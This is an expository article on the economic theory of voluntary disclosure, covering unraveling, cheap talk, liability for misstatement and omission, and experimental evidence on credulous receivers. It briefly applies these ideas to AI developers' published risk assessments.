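# The economics of voluntary disclosure under legal liability, applied to AI risk claims

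## A sender who knows more than its audience

In economics, voluntary disclosure is the release of information by someone who could have kept it private. A company that sells shares knows more about its prospects than investors do, and a manufacturer usually knows more about its product's faults than the shopper does. The theory of disclosure deals with when such a party reveals what it knows, how precisely it does so, and what its audience should conclude when it stays silent. Accounting researchers have developed much of the theory, since company reports are the obvious case. Legal liability matters because courts can penalise false statements and, where someone has a duty to speak, silence. The theory is also relevant to a newer kind of document, the reports in which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe how dangerous their own systems might be.

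The *sender* is the party that holds the information, and the *receiver* is the party that acts on what it hears. Crawford and Sobel (1982) used these names in *Strategic Information Transmission*, where a better-informed sender sends a possibly noisy signal to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them do. The sender's *private information* is what it knows and the receiver does not. The *state* is the underlying fact, whether or not the sender has discovered it.

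A sender would tell its audience everything if the two wanted the same thing, but their interests usually differ. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheaper over its lifetime, including fuel. Even if every figure on the chart is right, the buyer has reason to wonder why the salesman chose it and what the charts he held back would show.

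### A product of unknown safety

In a simple model, a seller's product has a safety level x between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Before the seller speaks, buyers consider every value equally likely. Buyers pay a price equal to the x they expect, so a product known to have x = 0.7 sells for 0.7, and one they know nothing about sells for 0.5, the average. The seller wants the highest price it can get. Jiang's *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, uses the same set-up for a manager selling a firm, with the firm's value in place of safety.

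*Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) explicitly makes the two assumptions needed for buyers to pay the full expected value: buyers compete with one another, and they care about the average outcome but not the risk around it. These simplifications keep the arithmetic easy and make the price directly reflect what buyers believe.

### What buyers believe about silence

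Buyers learn from what the seller does, including when it does nothing. *Bayesian updating* is the standard account of how they should learn. Buyers start with a probability for each possibility, consider how likely the seller's behaviour would be under each, and shift the probabilities towards the possibilities that make that behaviour more likely.

Suppose that three in four sellers have tested their product and know its safety, x, while the rest don't know x and can't prove that they don't. Suppose also that buyers expect a seller who knows x to prove it when it is above 1/2 and otherwise to stay silent. Out of 200 sellers, 50 don't know x and 150 do, and 75 of those 150 have an x below 1/2, so 125 sellers are silent. Buyers initially put the probability that a given seller is ignorant at 25%. If the seller stays silent, they raise that probability to 50 in 125, or 40%, and put the probability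 that it is hiding a low x at 60%. Average safety is 0.5 among ignorant sellers and 0.25 among those hiding a low x, so buyers pay a silent seller 0.35.

These beliefs about who stays silent are wrong. A seller that knows its x is 0.45 gets 0.35 by staying silent and 0.45 by showing its test, so it shows the test. If the dividing line is 1/3 instead, the silent sellers are the 50 ignorant ones, whose products average 1/2, and 50 who know their x is below 1/3, whose products average 1/6. Buyers therefore pay 1/3 for a silent seller's product. At that price, any seller that knows its x is above 1/3 gains by disclosing, and any seller that knows its x is below 1/3 gains by staying silent, so buyers' beliefs about silent sellers are correct.

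This is an *equilibrium* (technically, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium), in which every sender does the best it can given how receivers will react, and receivers' beliefs about silent senders match what those senders are actually like. The dividing line, here 1/3, is the *disclosure threshold*. It would fall to 0 if every seller had tested its product, buyers knew this, and proof cost nothing. This is the *unraveling* result, and most of the later models depart from it.

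An equilibrium is a set of strategies that are consistent with one another, but consistency isn't enough to predict what people will do. As Farrell and Rabin (1996) note in *Cheap Talk*, a set of strategies can meet every technical condition and still be one that no sensible person would expect to see.

### Messages that prove something and messages that don't

The seller in the example could prove its x. A *verifiable message* is one that a sender can send only if it is true, because the receiver can check it. Zhang (2022) describes such messages as ones that "can be vague but can never be wrong". A seller with x = 0.7 can show that x is 0.7 or that x is at least 0.5, but not that x is at least 0.8. Silence is equivalent to the message that x lies between 0 and 1, which everybody already knew.

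*Cheap talk* is a claim that any sender can make freely, whether or not it is true, and that proves nothing. Farrell and Rabin argue that receivers should not ignore it for that reason. In their example, a firm called Rayco has to put a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco considers the two equally likely. If Sally is happy only in the job that suits her ability, she will tell Rayco the truth, and Rayco can safely believe her.

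Farrell and Rabin then suppose that Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. She would now claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and still puts the odds at 50-50. In their example, Rayco gains 1 from correctly placing her in the demanding job, 3 from correctly placing her in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mistake. It therefore chooses the undemanding job, which has an expected payoff of 1.5 against 0.5. An able Sally gets a payoff of 0 there, although the demanding job would have given her 2 and Rayco 1. A certificate of ability that Rayco could check would get her the demanding job, so senders with good news have as much use for verifiability as receivers do.

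The sender's and receiver's interests can also partly overlap. Suppose Sally's ability lies on a scale, and the more able Rayco thinks she is, the better paid and more demanding her job will be. She would like Rayco to think her somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she gets a job she can't handle. Sobel and Crawford showed that in situations like this the sender in effect sends a *coarse message*, naming a range that contains the truth and leaving the receiver to guess within it. Only a few ranges are in use, so Sally can't exaggerate slightly, and claiming the next range up would overstate her ability by more than she wants. Farrell and Rabin explain that the more the sender wants to exaggerate, the less precise her statements must be. The model has no court or regulator, so a vague statement is not by itself evidence that the sender's lawyers influenced it.

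There is a wide middle ground between proof and cheap talk, where a sender can misreport but at a cost. Stocken (2012), in *Strategic Accounting Disclosure*, orders the accounting literature along this range, from models where senders can withhold information but not lie, through models where misleading is costly, to models where they can mislead freely. Law is one source of the cost, and may even be what makes a message verifiable in the first place. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms can withhold facts but not distort them, and concedes in a footnote that this requires anti-fraud laws strong enough to deter distortion. Where the laws are weaker, a model that assumes truthful messages does not apply.

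### Duties to disclose, and what one can be liable for

Disclosure is *voluntary* when the sender may lawfully stay silent, and *mandatory* when a law or rule requires it to speak. Company reporting includes both kinds. US securities law, as Stocken explains, requires firms to report some of what managers learn from their accounting systems, and managers decide whether to disclose the rest.

Disclosure can be voluntary in effect even when the law requires it. Dye, in his paper on the duty to disclose, compares such duties with speed limits, which some motorists ignore. Because monitoring is patchy and penalties are limited and uncertain, a firm can weigh the expected cost of breaking the rule against the gain from keeping quiet. For the purposes of the models, a legal duty therefore just adds an expected cost to silence. Dye contrasts his approach with an empirical paper by Heitzman, Wasley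 and Zimmerman, which assumes that firms obey every disclosure requirement. He points to the great number of enforcement actions and private lawsuits over withheld information. These cases show that some firms do make a choice, though they can't show how many simply comply.

A good rule may not require the finest possible detail, either. The statistician David Blackwell showed that finer information is at least as useful as coarser information to one person deciding alone. Stocken points out that this result fails once several parties react to each other. In a model he built with Paul Fischer, the sender and the receiver can both be worse off when the sender's information improves.

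A sender can be liable in three quite different ways.

- *Misstatement liability* is a penalty for saying something false or misleading. A maker's tests show that its ladder holds 90 kilograms, and it prints 150 on the label.
- *Omission liability* is a penalty for withholding what one had a duty to disclose. The maker knows that the hinge cracks in frost, the law requires it to warn buyers, and it says nothing.
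- *Liability for harm*, in the case of goods usually called product liability, attaches to the injury. The ladder collapses and the maker pays for the broken leg.

In Dye's models, damages for omission depend on the buyer's *overpayment*, the gap between what the buyer paid and what the buyer would have paid had the seller disclosed. Someone whose ladder never fails can therefore still collect. Liability for harm, by contrast, can fall on a maker that knew nothing and made no claims, at least in its strict form.

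Actual rules often combine these. Rule 10b-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which Dye quotes, forbids untrue statements of material fact (roughly, facts that a reasonable investor would think important). It also forbids omitting a material fact if the omission makes the statements misleading. Dye offers the rule as an example of an affirmative duty to disclose. That reading seems too broad, because the words he quotes cover half-truths but do not plainly apply to a firm that has made no statement.

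### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the state: the product's safety, equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| p | probability that the sender is informed, that is, knows x |
| t | disclosure threshold: an informed sender discloses an x above t and withholds an x below it |
| c | cost of disclosing, such as the fee for an outside test |
| d | probability of detection: the chance that a sender's breach later comes to light |
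| m | damages as a multiple of the buyer's overpayment |
| L | a fixed penalty, the same however large the overpayment |

In the example with 200 sellers, p was 3/4 and t was 1/3, with no costs or penalties. Dye's 2015 paper uses q for d and β for m. He notes that in securities cases, investors from whom information was withheld usually recover some of their overpayment but rarely close to all of it, so m is between 0 and 1.

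With a duty to disclose in force, an informed seller compares two amounts:

- if it discloses: x − c
- if it stays silent: the price buyers pay a silent seller − d × (m × overpayment + L)

Suppose buyers pay silent sellers 0.4, but this seller knows its x is 0.2, so silence brings an overpayment of 0.2. Let c = 0.05, d = 0.25, m = 1 and L = 0.1. The seller gets 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 if it discloses. If it breaks the duty by staying silent, it expects 0.4 − 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.325. Disclosure would be more profitable only if the chance of detection exceeded five in six.

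That calculation holds the price fixed at 0.4, but in a full model the price changes. Buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more, which is partly why Dye finds that, in a wide range of cases, a larger m leads sellers to disclose less often.

### AI developers as senders

An *AI risk assessment* is a developer's account of what dangerous things its model could do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards apply. The developer is the sender, since it has the model, the test results and the record of what went wrong. Customers, investors, regulators and the public are the receivers, and each makes a decision that depends partly on what the developer chooses to publish. The developer generally gains when they think the model is safer. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a model that is on the market, so parts of an assessment are close to verifiable. They have to take much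 of the rest on trust, and only the law and the developer's concern for its reputation make it more than cheap talk. The developer may not know x either, because a test can miss things a model can do, which is the case of p below 1. The running example fits badly in one respect, because its buyers bear the risk themselves and pay less for a product they think unsafe, whereas a dangerous AI model could injure people who never bought it and whose beliefs about its safety don't affect its price.

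## The unraveling result and its proof

In the example with 200 sellers, those with poor test results could stay silent and pass for sellers that had not tested. If buyers know that every seller has tested, and sellers can prove their results for free, every seller except the worst discloses, and buyers correctly infer that a silent seller is the worst.

The argument first appeared in Hart and Grossman's *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980), which looked at offers for a company's shares when the law makes the bidder state its purpose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised the result to a seller who knows the quality of a product. He concentrated on a monopolist because he thought it fairly obvious that, under competition, a good seller whom buyers lump together with bad ones will prove the difference and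 charge more. The monopoly case also matters because buyers know least about new products, which often have only one maker.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, turned the argument into a game between a salesman and a buyer, which he called a persuasion game. He also gave a general definition of better news, under which one signal is more favourable than another if it leaves the buyer more optimistic whatever the buyer believed beforehand. In a footnote, Milgrom calls his argument essentially the same as one in a 1980 working paper by Grossman, who cites Milgrom for the game-theoretic version.

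### Four grades of product

A product has grade 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, with 4 the best. Buyers pay the grade they expect. Each seller knows its product's grade and can either prove it or stay silent.

If buyers expect every seller to stay silent, they pay a silent seller the average, 2.5. A seller of grade 4 can get 4 by proving its grade, and a seller of grade 3 can get 3, so both disclose. Only grades 1 and 2 are then silent, so buyers pay a silent seller 1.5. A seller of grade 2 can now gain by disclosing, so it does too. That leaves only grade 1 silent, so buyers pay a silent seller 1, and the seller of grade 1 gets 1 whether or not it discloses.

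People work through these steps in their heads, so a market need not go through a period in which silent sellers get a price of 2.5. Grossman stresses that buyers also need no past experience with the seller, since they can work out who would gain from silence.

So far this shows only that universal silence can't last, but the argument extends to any group of grades that buyers expect to be silent. Buyers pay the group's average value, so if the group contains more than one grade, its best member is worth more than that and gains by disclosing. The group can therefore contain only one grade, and it must be grade 1. If it were grade 3, for example, buyers would pay 3 for a silent seller's product, and grades 1 and 2 would stay silent too. If even grade 1 discloses, buyers must still assume that any seller who unexpectedly stays silent is grade 1, because otherwise grade 1 would gain by staying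 silent.

### Vague but true messages

Besides proving their exact grade or staying silent, sellers can make true but imprecise claims. A grade 3 seller can say "at least 2" or "2 or 3". Suppose sellers of grades 2, 3 and 4 all say "at least 2". Buyers would pay 3, the average, so the grade 4 seller would do better by proving its grade. Buyers would then pay 2.5 for the remaining two, so the grade 3 seller would prove its grade too. Only the grade 2 seller would still say "at least 2", so buyers read the claim as exactly 2.

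Grossman's example is a box that may contain any number of apples up to 100. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. The same reasoning applies to odder messages, so a buyer told that a product is "grade 2 or grade 4" should conclude that it is grade 2.

The seller therefore neither gains nor loses by being vague. A grade 2 product sells for 2 whether the seller describes it as "exactly 2" or "at least 2", so vague wording can survive in a market where buyers end up fully informed. This is why Milgrom defines full disclosure as a report that leads the buyer to the same purchase as the complete data would. If senders strictly prefer vague wording, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong for them.

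Milgrom's proof covers silence, ranges and every other true message at once. With four sellers graded 1, 2, 3 and 4, each gets a price of at least its own grade in equilibrium, whatever they say, because it could always have proved that grade. The four prices therefore add up to at least 10. But buyers pay for each message the average grade of the sellers who send it, so the prices must add up to exactly 10, the sum of the grades. No seller can get more than its grade unless another gets less, and none will accept less, so each gets exactly its own grade.

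The unraveling result has one technical loophole: Milgrom's buyer could resolve to buy the same quantity whatever the salesman shows him. The salesman would then have no reason to show anything, and neither would gain by changing his behaviour alone. Milgrom rejects this outcome because a buyer who ignored precise evidence would be acting against his own interest. He therefore requires the buyer to respond sensibly to every report, including those that no salesman makes in equilibrium.

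### What the proof assumes

The result depends on five assumptions.

- Receivers know that the sender is informed. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests relaxing this by making the number of facts the salesman holds random, but leaves that to others.
- The sender can prove its claims. An outsider can count the oranges in a box or weigh a diamond. Nobody can easily check that a product will make the buyer happy, or that a doctor is the best ulcer doctor in the world.
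- Disclosure is free. Grossman says plainly that the theorem fails when it isn't. In the example above, grade 2 gains only 0.5 by leaving the silent group, so a testing fee of 0.6 would keep it there.
- Receivers are sceptical, and attribute silence or a vague message to the worst sender who could have chosen it. In the theory this follows from buyers thinking about the seller's motives. If buyers naively kept paying 2.5 for silence, grades 1 and 2 would both stay silent. Whether real people reason this way is a matter for experiments.
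- The sender always wants receivers to think better of it. At each step of the proof, the best of the silent sellers leaves because it gets a higher price by doing so.

Both models also assume that no one lies, which in practice may require something like the truth-in-advertising laws that Milgrom mentions. Grossman makes this assumption to find out what a duty to disclose would add to a law against lying. He finds that it adds nothing when disclosure is free, so in that case a penalty for misstatement that deters all lies makes a penalty for omission unnecessary.

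Grossman even thinks a broad duty to disclose could do harm. When something goes wrong after a sale, buyers can claim that the seller withheld information and search its records for evidence. A seller who foresees this discloses an enormous amount in advance, much of it irrelevant, and buyers may no longer be able to judge the product's quality from it. But he urges extreme caution about this policy conclusion because he had not worked out how far it extends to cases where disclosure is costly.

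Grossman shows that a warranty can sometimes substitute for proof when quality is too hard to prove. A buyer may be unable to check how well a car is built, but both sides can see whether it breaks down. Suppose a full warranty covers the buyer's whole loss, and the seller charges the most the buyer would pay for a product with that cover. Any contract that earns the seller more must leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so a buyer offered less than full cover should refuse. Good and bad sellers therefore both offer the full warranty. This protects the buyer without revealing the quality, as disclosure would. The argument holds only if the seller alone, or nearly alone, determines the chance of a breakdown. Grossman was surprised that warranties weren't more common, and noted that people can't usually buy theft insurance from the firm that sells them a burglar alarm.

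### Beyond one seller and one buyer

*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) extends the analysis to several parties who each hold private information and can make certifiable statements before they interact. For example, two rival manufacturers might each decide whether to publish audited costs before choosing how much to produce. If a firm always gains by appearing to have lower costs, because its rival then produces less, the firm with the lowest costs will publish first and the same chain of inference follows. The paper gives sufficient conditions for all private information to be revealed, with examples from standard games where this does and does not happen.

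Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, place the 1990 paper among those that rely on monotonic preferences, meaning that every type of sender would like to pass for a higher one. (A *type* is a sender with particular private information, such as a seller of grade 2.) Each type then needs only a message proving that it belongs to a group in which it is the lowest member. A seller of grade 2 must be able to prove "at least 2", but never has to prove that it isn't grade 3. This makes the assumption about proof less demanding than it looks, since a test with a pass mark can establish a minimum.

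Hagenbach and her co-authors also drop the requirement that everyone wants to look better. They define scepticism as attributing a message to a *worst-case type*, a type that no other possible sender of that message would want to be mistaken for. Some messages have no such type. For example, if A and B would each like to pass for the other, attributing silence to either one tempts the other to stay silent. An equilibrium with full disclosure exists when every message has a worst-case type and each type can prove that it belongs to a group in which it is a worst-case type.

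That is a weaker claim than the one about the four grades, where *every* equilibrium has full disclosure. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, separate the reasoning behind the two claims. Suspicious receivers can make concealment unprofitable, which is enough for full disclosure to be one possible outcome. For it to be the only outcome, every group of senders who pool (send the same message) must contain one who strictly gains by sending a different message. Much of the recent theory concerns settings where no sender in the pool gains by doing so.

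### Why good types may stay with bad ones

Suppose a seller in the four-grade example charges a fixed price of 2.9, so a buyer can only buy or walk away. If sellers with grades 2, 3 and 4 all say "at least 2", their average grade is 3, so the buyer buys. A grade 4 seller could prove that its grade is higher, but would gain nothing because it already makes the sale. A grade 2 seller benefits from the shared message, because a buyer who knew its grade would refuse. A grade 1 seller can't use the message because it would be false.

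With flexible prices, "at least 2" meant exactly 2. Here it covers grades 2, 3 and 4, because the better sellers have no reason to say more. This leaves the buyer worse off than under full disclosure. She gains 0.075 per seller she meets, averaged over all four grades, whereas under full disclosure she would buy only grades 3 and 4 and gain 0.3.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, treat the general case in which the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions. They find that an outcome in which each state leads to one definite action can arise in equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold. The sender must do at least as well in every state as it would by proving that state. The receiver must also be willing to take each action knowing only that the state is one of those that lead to it. Their applications include drug companies seeking approval from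 the US Food and Drug Administration, which is a yes-or-no decision.

Full disclosure remains possible in these settings. If buyers read "at least 2" as exactly 2, grades 3 and 4 have to prove their grades to make a sale, so the buyers' suspicion is correct. Buyers who trust the message are also right, on average. The equilibrium conditions don't determine which expectation will prevail, so the purely theoretical case for relying on voluntary disclosure is much weaker here than in Milgrom's model, where the buyer could buy any quantity and bought a little more with each improvement in the news.

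With more than two actions, the groups can take surprising forms. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a seller whose product has a quality anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The buyer takes the product with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise nothing. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and, in one version, 0.5 from the product alone. In the seller's best equilibrium:

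| True quality | What the buyer takes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | nothing |
| 1/4 to 5/16 | product with add-on |
| 5/16 to 11/16 | product alone |
| 11/16 to 1 | product with add-on |

Some rather poor products thus share a message with the best ones, while middling products sell without the add-on. The average quality behind the bundle message is 3/4, just enough to persuade the buyer. A seller whose product has quality 0.5 would like to send that message but can't, because it would be false, and proving 0.5 would only secure the sale the seller already makes. On average the seller earns 0.5625, compared with 0.375 under full disclosure.

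The seller's ability to prove quality still limits which plans it can carry out. If the product alone earns 0.6, the seller would like to commit, before learning the quality, to putting some products better than 3/4 in the middle group. But once it knew it had such a product, it would prove the quality and sell the bundle, so it would not follow the plan. Shishkin and his co-authors suggest that the wide range of equilibria may help explain why disclosure policies vary so much in practice. Their paper is theoretical, so this is a conjecture about real firms.

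Ali and his co-authors study a different obstacle, in which the receiver sets the terms after hearing the evidence. Their leading case reverses the usual roles. The buyer knows how much she values a good, and a monopolist then names a price. A buyer who proves exactly what she would pay will be charged that amount and gain nothing from the trade, so no buyer wants to leave a group this way.

Suppose valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the good costs nothing to make. With no information, the monopolist charges 1/2. Now suppose buyers with valuations below 1/2 prove only that their valuations are below 1/2, and the rest stay silent. The monopolist charges the first group 1/4 and still charges the silent group 1/2. Buyers with valuations between 1/4 and 1/2 now buy the good, the monopolist earns more, and nobody is worse off. No buyer gains by sending a different message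 if the monopolist assumes that any unexpected message comes from the buyer with the highest valuation who could have sent it. This suspicion helps keep the two groups stable, although it broke up the silent group in the original model.

Ali and his co-authors compare such equilibria with a benchmark in which the sender commits, before learning anything, to a rule for what the receiver will find out. They show that disclosure can produce payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair that such a rule could produce. They assume that the sender never strictly gains from full revelation, that every message has a worst-case type, and that some continuity conditions hold. The first assumption fails in the running example, where a seller's price rises with its proven safety, so their result doesn't overturn unraveling there.

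In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern about unraveling, in which people free to disclose their results would in effect have to. In the model of Ali and his co-authors, where a single insurer sets the terms, allowing disclosure could bring customers close to the best outcome that any disclosure rule could give them, or leave them worse off than a ban would. The outcome depends on which equilibrium the insurer and customers reach.

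## Whether real audiences draw the inference

Unraveling depends on buyers treating silence as a bad sign and sellers expecting them to. Experimenters can test this with a game in which the theory's other assumptions hold: everyone knows that the sender is informed, disclosure is free, and the rules allow only true messages. If senders still hide poor results, the reason must be how people reason about one another.

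Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game of this kind. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were too trusting of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The experimenters also asked players what they expected of each other. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. They seem to have withheld bad news because they correctly expected receivers to be too trusting.

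### Silence in a Munich laboratory

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) used the same design in half of its experiment and allowed vague messages in the other half. In Munich, 158 people were each assigned to be a sender or a receiver for 15 rounds, with a new random partner every round. The sender saw a whole number from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and the receiver had to guess it. Receivers did better the closer their guess was to the number, and senders did better the higher the guess. In the precise version, with 78 people, a sender could prove the exact number or stay silent. In the flexible version, with 80, a sender could also name any range that contained the number.

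In the precise version, senders with a 0 or a 1 hardly ever disclosed, those with a 2 disclosed 40% of the time, and those with a 3 or more disclosed over 80% of the time. If every receiver were fully sceptical, only senders with a 0 would have had reason to stay silent. Silent senders had an average of 1.25, and receivers guessed about 1.65.

The guesses about silent senders that make up that average fell into two clusters. One was around 1, which is roughly right. The other was at 2.5, the average of all six numbers, which is what someone would guess if silence carried no information. Because some receivers were credulous, senders with middling numbers stayed silent too, so a receiver who assumed the worst and always guessed 0 would have been too harsh.

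### How credulous buyers change the best message

Deversi and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model by Hagenbach and Koessler. In the model, a credulous receiver believes a message's literal content but infers nothing from the sender's choice of message. She assumes that a silent sender is average and, when a sender gives a range, that the true value is its midpoint.

The idea carries over to the product of unknown safety. Let n be the share of buyers who are credulous, and let the price be the average of what all buyers think the product is worth. Suppose for now that a seller can only prove its exact x or stay silent. Credulous buyers value a silent seller's product at 1/2. Sceptical buyers know that silent sellers lie below the threshold t, so they value it at t/2. A seller exactly at the threshold gets the same price either way:

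t = n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × t/2, which gives t = n / (1 + n)

With no credulous buyers, t is 0 and every seller discloses. If one buyer in three is credulous, t is 1/4, so a quarter of sellers stay silent. Even the sceptical buyers then lose information, because they know that a silent seller is below 1/4 but not how far below.

If sellers can instead make vague but true claims, a seller with x = 0.2 can say "at least 0.2". Sceptical buyers read this as exactly 0.2, and credulous ones read it as 0.6, the midpoint between 0.2 and the maximum of 1. If one buyer in three is credulous, the price is 0.33, compared with 0.2 for proving the exact figure and 0.25 for staying silent under the stricter rule. Claiming a lower minimum would reduce both groups' estimates, so the seller does best by stating its true x as the minimum.

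Sellers here strictly prefer vague wording if any buyers are credulous, whereas sellers in the four-grade example gained nothing from it. Sceptical buyers can still infer the true value from the minimum in each claim, because every seller words its claim in the same way.

Many of the Munich senders worked this out. In the flexible version, the most common message from senders with a 2, 3, 4 or 5 was the one the model predicts, although those with a 1 more often stayed silent. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time, compared with 51.5% in the precise version. When they were vague or silent, the true number lay on average 13% of the way up the range they had left open. Receivers guessed 25% of the way up, and their guesses again clustered at the bottom and the middle of the range.

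### Whether requiring precision helps

A regulator could leave disclosure voluntary but require anyone who discloses to be exact. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest has a similar rule, under which a company that advertises a "very good" rating must also print the numerical mark. Such a rule helps credulous readers but can hurt sceptical ones, because some senders who would have made a vague claim say nothing instead. In the model of Deversi and colleagues, the rule always makes readers' guesses more accurate on average. If half the readers are credulous, the average squared error is 0.75 under the rule and 1.15 when vague claims are allowed.

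Their experiment gives this only moderate support. Across all games, the average error was 0.06 lower in the precise version, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap grows to 0.16 and becomes statistically significant when they keep only the 70% of games in which the sender played the model's best strategy. They argue that real firms have more experience and more at stake than laboratory senders, which seems a reasonable defense of the restriction for a large company with a marketing department. But, as they acknowledge, they were testing a hypothesis formed after the fact.

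The result for credulous receivers is more robust, since precision cut their average error by about 0.25 whichever games the comparison included. But the label "credulous" covers the 43% of receivers who gave the fully credulous guess in at least 15% of the rounds where the sender was vague or silent, so some of them reasoned sceptically most of the time.

Deversi and colleagues also point out that an organisation may use a range because it is honestly unsure. Forcing it to give one number would leave readers too confident. Their experiment can't show how much this matters, because every sender knew the number exactly.

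### What feedback teaches

After each round, the players in Munich saw the true number and the guess. In the flexible version, receivers guessed 32% of the way up the open range during the first five rounds and 19% during the last five. In the precise version, their average guess about a silent sender fell from 1.9 to 1.35. Receivers still significantly overestimated senders at every stage.

As receivers became more suspicious, senders with a 2 went from disclosing 21% of the time to 67%, so the numbers that stayed hidden were lower on average. If the six numbers came up equally often, the disclosure rates imply that silent senders' numbers averaged about 1.6 in the first five rounds and 1.1 in the last five. Receivers therefore overestimated the hidden numbers by roughly 0.3 both at the start and at the end. Experience reduced errors overall, but apparently more because senders disclosed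 more often than because receivers got better at guessing hidden numbers.

Earlier experiments came closer to the theory. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), King and Wallin (1991), and Dickhaut and co-authors (2003) all found full unraveling after enough repetition. But they used auctions and had several receivers, so the players' behavior could have other explanations, as Deversi and colleagues note.

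Such feedback is rare. Each time a sender stayed silent, the Munich receivers learned within moments what had been withheld, and then they faced the same problem again. Someone who buys a car every ten years and never finds out what the seller's tests showed has little to learn from.

### When scepticism is difficult or unwelcome

In some games the sceptical reading is hard to identify. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, varied which types of sender wanted to be mistaken for which other types. In some of their games these incentives formed a cycle, so some messages had no worst-case type for receivers to suspect. Receivers did better, and senders worse, in the games without cycles. An early abstract of the paper, *An experimental investigation of communication with evidence*, reports that receivers in those games tended to be sceptical of vague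 messages and became more so over time. Players mostly behaved as if they were ruling out obviously bad strategies step by step, which takes less foresight than playing a full equilibrium.

Complexity can also keep audiences from drawing the inference. Deversi and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders had to disclose their number but could present it as a long sum. Senders with low numbers chose complicated sums, and some receivers got them wrong because they overrated their ability to solve them. Audiences face a further puzzle when a sender with several facts reports only some of them. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, a laboratory study of this problem, gives the example of a firm that sells in Boston and New York but presents only its New York results. Investors then have to decide whether the omission means that Boston did worse.

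People may also avoid a sceptical conclusion because they dislike it. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) had receivers take an intelligence test. In half of the treatments, the hidden number was the receiver's own rank on that test, and in the other half it was a meaningless rank. The experimenters also varied whether senders wanted high or low guesses, so when the rank was the receiver's own, the sceptical reading of a vague message was flattering in some treatments and unflattering in others. Over 2,000 games without feedback, receivers were significantly less sceptical when scepticism meant believing they had done badly, but no more sceptical than usual when it meant believing they had done well. These are comparisons between groups, since each receiver played only one version. The results suggest that people can reason sceptically about their own intelligence, but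 do so less when the answer is unwelcome.

All these senders had to tell the truth. *Hiding an inconvenient truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2011) reports a game in which senders could also lie. A leader knew the value of a joint project, and a follower had to decide whether to contribute to it. At an intermediate value, the pair did best if both contributed, but each was better off holding back. A leader who admitted that the value was intermediate risked losing the follower's contribution. Leaders hid it with lies and, where the rules allowed, with vague statements. Vague statements can thus conceal what a lie would, which matters when the law punishes only lies. In this game, concealment also served the players' shared interest by keeping both contributing.

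### Salad dressing

US food companies could choose whether to print nutrition labels until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required most of them to. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket scanner data for salad dressings before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. The unlabelled dressings still differed widely in fat content, and the fattest of them lost significant sales once they had to carry a label.

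Unraveling was therefore only partial. Labels were cheap and credible, so in theory the makers of moderately fatty dressings should have used them to show that theirs weren't the fattest. They may have stayed silent because shoppers trusted unlabelled dressings too much, because most shoppers didn't care about fat, or because even the small cost of a label outweighed the gain. Even shoppers who correctly believed that unlabelled dressings were fatty on average would have learned something from seeing which were the fattest, so the fall in sales doesn't prove that shoppers were credulous.

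Other markets show the same pattern. Film studios avoid showing weak films to critics before release, and poor health maintenance organisations (a type of US health insurer) don't seek outside accreditation, according to studies that Deversi and colleagues cite. A survey by Dranove and Jin, which Hagenbach and Saucet summarise, found incomplete disclosure in many markets and offered explanations that don't assume buyers are credulous, such as disclosure costs and senders who lack the information themselves. Field studies show that silence is common, but the evidence that readers misjudge it comes mainly from laboratory experiments.

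### From volunteers to regulators and investors

The Munich subjects were laboratory volunteers playing for a prize of €8. Experts are probably better at drawing the inference. Li and Schipper, and later Hagenbach and Saucet, found that receivers with higher test scores were more sceptical. Deversi and colleagues likewise expect the referees of a scientific paper to be mostly sophisticated and the general public to be more credulous, though they tested neither group. They suggest that flexible wording may be preferable when informing the referees matters more.

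Professional readers also face difficulties that the volunteers didn't. Every receiver in these games knew what information the sender had, what it wanted and how likely each number was, whereas a regulator has to estimate all three. An investor who already owns the shares, or an official who has already approved the product, may find the sceptical reading as unwelcome as a low test score. An analyst who follows quarterly earnings soon learns what a silent company was hiding, but a regulator of rare accidents may wait years for that feedback. On the other hand, a regulator can often ask follow-up questions or demand documents, which no receiver in these games could do.

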